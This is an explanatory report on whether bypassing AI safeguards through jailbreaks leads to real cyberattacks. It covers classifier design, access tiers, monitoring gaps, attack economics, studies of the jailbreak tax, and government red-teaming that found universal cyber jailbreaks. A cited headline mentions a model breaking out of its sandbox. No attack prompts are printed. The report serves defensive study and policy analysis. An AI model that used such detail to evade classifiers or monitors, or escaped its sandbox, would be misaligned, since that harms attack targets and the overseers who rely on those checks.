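# From jailbreak to cyberattack: whether bypassed AI safeguards lead to real attacks on websites and public services

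## What safeguards, jailbreaks and cyberattacks are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop the model from helping with harm. Jailbreaks matter for computer security because the most capable general models, known as frontier models, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Someone who jailbreaks such a model might use it to attack the website of a shop, a hospital or a tax office. A cyberattack takes longer than a jailbreak, which produces only text, code or actions by the model, and it must succeed against a particular target whose owners may be watching. How closely jailbreaks and cyberattacks are linked depends on what the safeguards cover, the type of jailbreak, and how much of the attack the model can carry out.

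Much of the public information about safeguards comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which has lighter ones, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept this split in later versions, most recently 5.2 in November.

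### The layers of safeguards

Developers stack several safeguards on a frontier model because none of them works perfectly alone. Engineers call this defence in depth.

The innermost layer is training. A developer shows the model examples of good conduct, such as declining to write ransomware (software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays), and then reinforces the kinds of answer that human or AI raters prefer. This catches the plainly worded harmful request. Its weakness is well known. Safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), so further training on harmful material, or an adversarial prompt, can bring the ability back out. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft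 and OpenAI.)

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, read requests and answers, and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version, describes two stages of screening. First, a very light detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the escalated conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block. The probe runs first because running a full language model over every conversation would be slow and expensive. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model acts by itself.

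Classifiers read answers as well as requests, so they can stop a harmful answer that the model's training failed to prevent. They also sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe go through. It calls this buffer the safety margin. The buffer inconveniences legitimate users, and Anthropic has been reducing that burden. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards remain as robust as before.

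When the classifiers block a request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model with its own safeguards, answers instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company considers Fable 5.1 only about as good at such tasks as Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, however, the same underlying model built a working exploit (code that makes use of a flaw) in 245 of 250 trials against an older version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic had given it known crashes to start from and left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the figure measures skill at one task, not success against a browser in normal use.

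Access rules govern who may use which of a model's abilities. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals apply for models with reduced blocking, and since October 2026 the company has offered them three tiers. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak, with tiers named Blue and Red. Such rules can keep anonymous users away from the least guarded version of a model. They are weaker against vetted users who later turn malicious, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that applicants can fabricate credentials. Strict vetting may also exclude small organisations that lack the staff to pass it.

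Developers monitor use after the fact to find patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as an account that spends an hour asking ever more specific questions about exploiting systems. This comes too late to prevent the first bad answer, but it lets a developer close the account and learn which jailbreaks people are using. Because monitoring requires records, Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, a policy with "real costs", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. With version 5.1, eligible business customers can use the model with no data retention while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Monitoring of those customers is presumably weaker until that system is in place.

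Classifiers, access rules and monitoring normally run on the developer's systems, so they don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines. The only safeguard left is the model's refusal training.

### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

A technician who wants to fix flaws in a hospital's booking system might ask a model to find them, and an extortionist who wants to exploit them might send the same request. Security people call abilities that serve both purposes dual use, and *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats the problem of telling these uses apart as a central dilemma in AI security. The honest and criminal cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a classifier cannot reliably check either.

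In July 2026 Anthropic published the policy behind Fable 5's classifiers. It sorts cyber requests into four classes, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless.

| Class | A plain example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by trying to break in, with its permission | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
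| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services an organisation exposes to the public internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing a flaw that somebody has already identified | Allow; a block is a false alarm |

The top class is for uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware, which has almost no defensive value. Deciding what belongs in it is still partly a judgement call. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques on its prohibited list, but it blocks them because they recur in real attacks and can do so much damage.

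Finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or its set-up that an attacker could use, has been the hardest activity to classify as allowed or blocked. In July Anthropic meant to block only the search for flaws that other widely available models would miss. In September, with Fable 5.1, it allowed all users to search for flaws in source code, the human-readable text of a program, if they supply the code. It kept the block on searching compiled binaries, the form in which software usually ships, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. Requests to write exploits or run practice break-ins still go to a weaker model. Anthropic defends this policy by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what needs fixing. That view is long-standing among security researchers, but it depends on defenders making the repairs, and Anthropic acknowledges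 that attackers can sometimes build exploits from published reports of flaws.

These four classes leave out some activities that matter a good deal to criminals, such as fraud, scams that involve no malicious software, and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. The cyber classifiers don't cover these, but separate classifiers cover some of them.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the user something the classifiers would normally block, but only within the safety margin or the ambiguous area next to it, and the content is very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours with the same technique.

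In the hospital example, a user with a minor jailbreak might get Fable to point out a simple flaw that several other models would have found without a jailbreak. With a narrow jailbreak, the user might get a working exploit for one kind of flaw and then be refused at the next request. A universal jailbreak would keep the model helping across different kinds of tasks. Readers can therefore infer very little about the danger from the news alone that someone has jailbroken a model.

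Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that universal ones will probably be found eventually. It aims to ensure that any jailbreaks people find are either narrow or take a lot of resources to produce, and that monitoring catches successful attacks quickly. Anthropic says that outside testers, including the British and American governments, and its own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June 2026. In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The outside testing gives these statements some weight, but they cover only jailbreaks that testers found or somebody disclosed, and Anthropic is rating the severity of attacks on its own product. Governments may rate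 them differently. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak that the company classed as minor.

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a series of steps, often called a kill chain. For example, the target might be a town council whose residents pay fines and claim benefits through its website.

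The attacker first chooses the council over other possible victims and learns what systems it runs and who works there. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through a flaw in the website's software, with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee. The machine behind the website may not hold anything worth having, so the attacker has to reach other computers and gain wider permissions without setting off an alarm. Only then can the attacker take or damage something, for example by copying the residents' records or locking the files so that the benefits office cannot work. To profit, the attacker must still find a buyer for the records or get the council to agree to pay, and then collect the money without getting caught.

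Not every real attack includes every stage. A vandal or a hostile state may have no interest in money. An attacker can also flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, without breaking into it.

Anthropic's classes follow roughly the same order as these stages. Examining a target from outside is mostly low-risk dual use. Breaking in and moving further are high-risk dual use, and stealing data or wrecking systems is prohibited. Turning the result into money falls largely outside the cyber classifiers, as do fraud and financial crime. The filter is therefore loosest at the start of an attack, where honest and criminal work look most alike, and gets stricter as the attack gets closer to causing harm.

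The breadth of a jailbreak matters for the same reason. A narrow jailbreak helps an attacker with only one stage. The attacker must complete the others alone or with other tools, and the case against alarm rests on that remaining effort. Anthropic says that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover them all. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that the critical bottleneck can be at any stage. A narrow jailbreak that opens the one step an attacker could not manage may be more useful to that attacker than a broad one that speeds up the easy steps.

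### Chatbots that advise and agents that act

How much work remains also depends on who, or what, carries it out. A chatbot gives advice, but the person using it has to run the code, interpret error messages, ask follow-up questions and recognise wrong answers. The execution gap is the difference between what a model can explain or write and an attack that works on a real target, and with a chatbot a person has to close all of it.

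An agent is a model that acts through tools. Software around the model, called scaffolding, connects it to a command line or a web browser and returns the result of each action, so the model can correct failed attempts and continue over many steps. This means an agent can do some of the debugging that attackers used to do themselves.

The large developers treat AI-assisted attacks and fully autonomous attacks as separate dangers. According to the Forum's summary, their risk policies converge on two thresholds. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a system that can conduct an attack from end to end without human intervention. The skill and working hours of the people involved limit an assisted attack, whereas a fully autonomous system could run around the clock against many targets at once. Anthropic similarly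 distinguishes models that still need human input to complete a large operation from models that can conduct one completely on their own, with new offensive methods and the persistence to adapt. In September 2026 it placed Mythos 5.1 in the first group, while noting that the model was getting closer to the second.

Agents do not weaken every safeguard. When an agent runs on the developer's service, classifiers check each step, so a jailbreak has to keep working for the whole run, whereas a chatbot user might need only one useful answer. There is no such check when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

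This report is about how often bypassing an AI safeguard leads to harm to a real service. Such harm could mean that a town's residents cannot claim their benefits, or that their records are put up for sale.

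## The argument that harmful know-how is not yet an attack

Some security researchers doubt that a jailbroken answer gets an attacker very far. In its strongest form, their argument is that a jailbreak produces text or code, and the code often fails on a real target. Somebody then has to notice the failure, work out the cause and adapt the code, while the target's owners patch flaws and look for intruders. The attacker also needs a motive and, in most crime, a way to turn the break-in into money. Much of what the model explained was already available from published tools or open-weight models. If all this is right, a lack of know-how was not what prevented most attacks, so a new source of it will lead to few more.

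### Getting from an answer to a working attack

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) tested how good such answers were by writing 100 questions an attacker might ask a chatbot in the middle of a job, such as why a script isn't saving its output. The questions needed no jailbreak because they looked like ordinary technical work. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the requests but answered only 33% to 55% correctly. A beginner may lose days to a wrong answer that an expert could spot and discard. These models are now about two years old, and current ones would presumably score much higher.

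Their main argument, which doesn't depend on those scores, is that a test of ability measures only one part of risk. The rest depends on whether attackers adopt the ability and how much harm they do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, reaches more victims at once, needs little skill or gets past existing defences. The harm is greater if very capable groups adopt the tool, if it makes new kinds of attack possible, or if it lets people attack who could not before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the chatbot helper a moderate risk by these measures. It sped up known techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge.

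Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. So phishing was probably limited by the supply of web addresses, not of well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that slow adoption could also explain the figures, and later evidence favours that explanation at least in part. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) concluded that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people through phishing and deepfakes.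 Most AI-driven attacks on software, by contrast, were still research demonstrations.

The best evidence on debugging comes from conversations among criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They found no significant evidence that novices had successfully used jailbroken models to learn or to build working tools. Forum members who could already program did save time, mostly on generic coding that no safeguard would block. For attacks, people still relied on cheap, ready-made scripts that already worked.

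The researchers then added data up to July 2026. By then, forum users had taken up Claude in large numbers, again mainly for generic coding, and beginners were still complaining that getting anything useful took real expertise. Forums give an incomplete picture of crime, since successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet and the most professional groups may not post there at all. Hughes and colleagues reply that people who sell criminal tools would advertise a method that worked. That is a fair point about the mass market, but it hardly applies to a skilled group working in private.

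### Why most possible attacks never happen

Long before chatbots, economists of cybercrime were asking why everyone isn't hacked every day, given that most people ignore most security advice. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, answers that an attacker who wants money has to find a worthwhile victim, break in, and turn the access into cash. The average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost of all three steps. Many attacks that would work technically are therefore unprofitable.

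Worthwhile victims are hard to find. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to profit. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women who have breast cancer than among those who don't, even though doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from.

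*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 report from Microsoft Research, makes the same point with the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of a pet. An attacker who knows the name might get into an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who has to put effort into each victim therefore concentrates on the few with an unusual amount to lose and leaves nearly everyone else alone.

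Turning stolen passwords into money is a separate obstacle. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers. The supply of mules therefore limits how much thieves can take, and a thief who used a model to steal twice as many passwords would not earn twice as much. Hughes and colleagues found something similar in 2026 among forum users, who kept announcing finished AI-assisted software projects and then complaining that they couldn't make money from them.

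This economic case is strongest for crimes against ordinary consumers. Herley mentions ransomware only briefly as a possible strategy, and that part of the analysis is out of date. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe ransomware as popular because it pays well per victim, works on almost any machine that stores data, and comes with ready-made tools. Criminals can make much more money from an organisation that must get its systems running again than from a stolen email password. And a vandal who only wants to deface a tax office's website just needs to get in.

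Defenders also make attacks harder. An attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so it attracts countermeasures as well as competitors. Even against a single target, AI cannot speed up every step. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that attackers still have to wait for someone to open a phishing email, that stolen files travel no faster than the network allows, and that intruders often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow attacks further, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

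### What attackers could already do

The claim that the know-how was available anyway is about uplift, or how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than with other available tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The ladder is what the attacker already has, such as skills, money, staff and tools, and a model can add some of the missing rungs. The same jailbreak might add nothing for a state agency, give a small criminal gang the one rung it needs to reach the gate, and add a few rungs for a teenager but still leave them far below it.

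Uplift is therefore a comparison, so a model's answers alone are not enough to measure it. Measuring it directly requires similar people to attempt the same attack with and without the model, as the research organisation RAND has arranged. Without such a comparison, someone who sees a jailbroken model produce an exploit may credit the model with something they could have found in a minute with a search engine.

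The baseline also includes open-weight models, which an attacker can turn to if a guarded model refuses. But forum evidence suggests that they have been a poor substitute. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024 jailbreaks for mainstream models became harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Users turned to open-weight models on their own machines but found them slower, much less capable and demanding to run. The researchers, who are otherwise critical of claims about AI and crime, took this as compelling evidence that safeguards were hindering novices.

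This finding weakens the claim that everything was available anyway. People would not spend so much effort jailbreaking guarded models if the free alternatives were just as good. But the gap can close. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that if open-weight models keep pace, attackers will increasingly choose them, and developers will see less of the misuse. Jailbreaking any particular commercial model would then matter less, because attackers would lose little by going elsewhere, but the total danger would be higher. A small uplift from a jailbreak therefore does not prove that AI-assisted attacks are rare or harmless.

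### Where AI lowers the cost of an attack

Google DeepMind turned the idea of remaining work into a method for testing models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. They chose a representative set of attacks, including phishing, malware and flooding a service with traffic, and divided each into stages. They then considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. The most difficult stages are the bottlenecks, and the tests measure whether a model makes them easier.

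The result that Rodriguez and colleagues published in March 2025 is now out of date. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 30 commands per attempt, and it solved 12 of 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, six of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It did best at staying hidden, solving 40% of those challenges, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, solving about 6%. The model kept making small mistakes in its commands, which caused long sequences to fail, and it tended to fall back on generic tactics or slight variations of an idea that had already failed. They concluded that it could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor help significantly with a high-impact one.

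Exploitation was the Gemini model's weakest skill. Fable 5.1's results against Firefox eighteen months later come from a very different test, but they show that exploitation is no longer a general weakness of frontier models. The framework remains more useful than the score because it distinguishes a bottleneck that AI has removed from the ones that remain.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the remaining stages matter. Suppose the attack on the town council has five stages, from choosing the target to getting paid, and fails if any stage fails. If each stage independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

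| Invented case | Chance of complete success | Average successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All five stages at 50% | 3% | 31 |
| One stage certain, the other four at 50% | 6% | 63 |
| All five stages at 80% | 33% | 328 |

A jailbreak that makes the break-in certain only doubles the attacker's overall chance of success, from 3% to 6%. This case best supports the friction argument. Help that raises the chance of success at every stage to 80% is much more dangerous, because the improvements multiply and raise the overall chance to more than ten times the original 3%.

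Help with one stage matters more if that stage is much harder than the rest. If the break-in has a 5% chance of success and each of the other four stages has a 50% chance, the whole attack succeeds about 0.3% of the time. A narrow jailbreak that makes the break-in certain raises that to about 6%, a twentyfold increase. So the friction argument holds for help with one stage only if that stage was not the main obstacle.

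Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on what each attempt costs. At a success rate of about 3%, a thousand attempts produce about 31 successes. If each success is worth $10,000, an attempt brings in about $310 on average. An attacker who has to spend $1,000 of skilled labour on each attempt will lose money and probably not bother. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the same attack becomes very profitable even though it is no more likely to work. Herley's rule, which explains why most attacks never happen, implies that this attack should now happen.

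These sums depend on the attempts being different from one another. Lohn notes that when a worm or a network of hijacked computers repeats one technique against a target, the attempts usually all fail or all succeed. A thousand copies of the same broken code will not get into the council. An AI system that invents a new approach each time is another matter. Lohn gives the chance of at least one success as

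L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

where p is the chance that any one defence fails, n is the number of defences and N is the number of independent attempts. If the council's five stages are five defences that each fail half the time, a thousand varied attempts are practically certain to succeed at least once. But with ten more defences of the same mediocre quality, the chance falls back to about 3%. Lohn's general conclusion is that a few extra layers can offset an enormous increase in attempts.

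That is more encouraging for a bank, which can afford many layers of defence, than for a small public website, since Lohn says that a service exposed directly to the internet may have few. The result also changes if attackers learn from failure. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 is below 5%. But if AI halves the number of attempts needed per defence, at least one breach is almost certain under the same formula.

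### Where the argument weakens

A central question is therefore whether AI helps at one stage or at many. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate AI's effect on nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. To avoid treating the stages as independent, they asked for the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before. They estimated that AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. This suggests that AI helps throughout an attack, which is where the friction argument is weakest.

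These estimates are very uncertain, however. Most came from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts assessed one of the cases and expected a considerably larger increase than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The practical obstacles to an attack also shrink as models improve. The need to debug slows an attacker only until an agent can do it, and agents have begun to complete whole chains of steps by themselves. A would-be biological attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, as CSIS notes, but a cyber operation can take place entirely online. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that a change in technology could suddenly make an unlikely kind of misuse practical, and that broad testing of abilities can give early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and still need some way to decide what to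 test first.

Skilled attackers face less friction because they can recognise a wrong answer, repair faulty code and find a buyer for what they steal. The forum study found that the benefits went mainly to such people, so its reassuring result about novices doesn't apply to them. For the most capable attackers, the uplift may be small again. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that states already had all the resources they needed, and that the group to worry about was competent criminal gangs short of money and working hours.

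Cheaper work gives such a gang more victims to choose from. Carlini and colleagues treat the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If a model finds simple flaws cheaply, obscure programs become worth attacking too, possibly including a council's little-used booking system. Carlini and colleagues add that errors matter less to criminals than to most users of AI, since an attacker whose model reports a flaw that doesn't exist in 10% of cases loses only about 10% of the value. This assumes that a failed attempt costs little and alerts nobody, which will not always be true.

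*Offense at Scale* (2026), from Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, calls the old protection "attacker scarcity". A software firm with 50 employees was fairly safe from expert intruders because they were few and had better targets. Irregular argues that this protection can disappear before AI automates a complete attack, because models only need to speed up the steps that used to require rare specialists. The company has a commercial interest in the warning, but the reasoning follows from the same economics Herley used to explain why so many people escape harm.

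A low success rate is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. In the invented example, 97% of attempts fail, but the 31 successes could leave 31 councils unable to pay benefits. One success against a shared supplier could have the same effect.

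## How much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. A jailbreak changes the model's input, and a change that gets past a refusal can also lower the quality of its answers. If the loss is large, an attacker who jailbreaks a frontier model gets only the help of a much weaker one. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found large losses. In 2026, researchers found much smaller losses in stronger models, and almost none in one test on cybersecurity tasks.

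### Early evidence of a large tax

Papers that introduced new jailbreaks used to report success rates close to 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that these rates were inflated because many researchers counted any answer that wasn't an outright refusal as a success, even if it was vague or incoherent. Their own method gave refusals zero and scored other answers on how specific and convincing they were. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a simple search for refusal phrases gave scores that were too high by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their method was almost unbiased.

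Researchers tried 37 jailbreaks on three models, including GPT-4o, and most produced poor answers. To find out why, they applied the same jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and to harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to worsen the answers most. The researchers pointed out that someone who wants help hacking a website needs a jailbreak that leaves the model's coding ability intact. But an attacker who could try all 37 and keep the best answer to each question would have scored at least 0.95 on every model.

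The scoring method still affects the results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six methods that all use the same AI judge, and some, including StrongREJECT, agree with human raters much better than others.

Judging a harmful answer takes expertise, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used school mathematics and other questions with known answers. They made models refuse these harmless questions, jailbroke the models, and checked whether the answers were right. They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

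jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

"Accuracy after" covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

The worst of the eight jailbreaks tested cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others caused almost no loss. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model would lose. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which suggested that the loss might persist as models improved.

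### A smaller tax on stronger models

Jailbreaks no longer cause the loss of ability they once did, at least in Anthropic's models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, including government testers and people who submitted jailbreaks for a reward. The researchers asked each question in ten different ways and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

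Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its highest thinking effort, the setting that lets it reason longest before answering. The table gives both models' accuracy, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, before and after | Share lost | Opus 4.6, before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
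| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (planning genetic work) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |

These losses are relative, and absolute losses can give a different impression. On CloningScenarios, Haiku's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 39.7%, a loss of 17.9 percentage points, or 31% of its original score. Opus fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a larger loss in points (23.8) but a smaller share of its original score (25%). An attacker would care more about the accuracy that remains, and the jailbroken Opus still scored 15.6 points higher than Haiku without a jailbreak.

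CloningScenarios also accounts for nearly two-thirds of Opus's average loss. On the other four benchmarks, Opus lost about 3.5% on average.

Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to understand what the jailbroken prompt was asking, so they went wrong before attempting the problem. Stronger models understood more of the prompts. This may explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from size in older models, although the two studies also used different jailbreaks and questions.

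The jailbroken Opus 4.6 outperformed an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on all five benchmarks. An attacker who chose a weaker model to avoid jailbreaking would therefore have got worse answers. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that users of cybercrime forums prefer jailbroken commercial models.

The average over 28 jailbreaks probably overstates how much model ability a capable attacker loses, because the attacker needs only one jailbreak that works well. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest one got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past them, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% at the highest thinking effort. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this jailbreak does more damage to the answers as it gets better at evading classifiers, and found no such trade-off.

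### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbroken models lost more of their performance on questions that require reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning of the five benchmarks, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for the problem, and that small errors then accumulate across steps. They did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks.

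If errors do build up, a small loss of ability could matter a good deal in an attack with many steps. An agent that must complete 20 steps in a row, and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, finishes the whole task about 82% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its success at each step to 97%, it finishes about 54% of the time, a drop of about a third.

Zhu and colleagues did see a larger loss in a preliminary test of this kind. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests. Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. Across nine jailbreaks, the average relative loss was 40%, which is equivalent to a score of about 35%. The loss ranged from under 2% to 76%, depending on the jailbreak.

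The 40% figure offers little reassurance, because the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions and expect that a more skilled attacker could preserve more of the agent's ability. But the agent also often behaved in ways that a real monitor would have flagged, so it might not achieve even these scores on a monitored service.

The main results also provide little direct evidence about cyberattacks. All five benchmarks consist of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, and all five models are from one company. Multiple choice makes the tax look smaller than it is, because a model that has lost all its knowledge can still guess. With four options, as on WMDP Bio, guessing gets about 25% right. Counting only the accuracy above that level raises Haiku's loss on WMDP Bio from 33% to 47% and Opus's from 2% to 3%, which widens the gap between weak and strong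 models. A more serious limit is that picking the right answer from a list is very different from breaking into a council's website, where nobody supplies the options and the code has to run.

### Universal cyber jailbreaks found before launch

Developers' own tests more closely resemble a cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, which can take hundreds of actions. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a relative loss of less than 1%.

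With blocking switched on, the model solved only 10% of the tasks using the same jailbreak, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The blocking was the attacker's obstacle in this test, since the jailbreak itself hardly affected the quality of the model's work. The result covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI chose because it was the best, so it does not contradict the 40% average from the biology agent, but it does show that a model can be jailbroken without losing much ability on long tasks.

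OpenAI also let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, attack the safeguards before launch. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its ability on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

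GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6, could also be jailbroken. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

Ordinary attackers would probably need longer than the testers did. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the system that decides what to block, and could immediately see how the classifiers rated each attempt. An outsider has none of this access and risks losing their account after repeated attempts.

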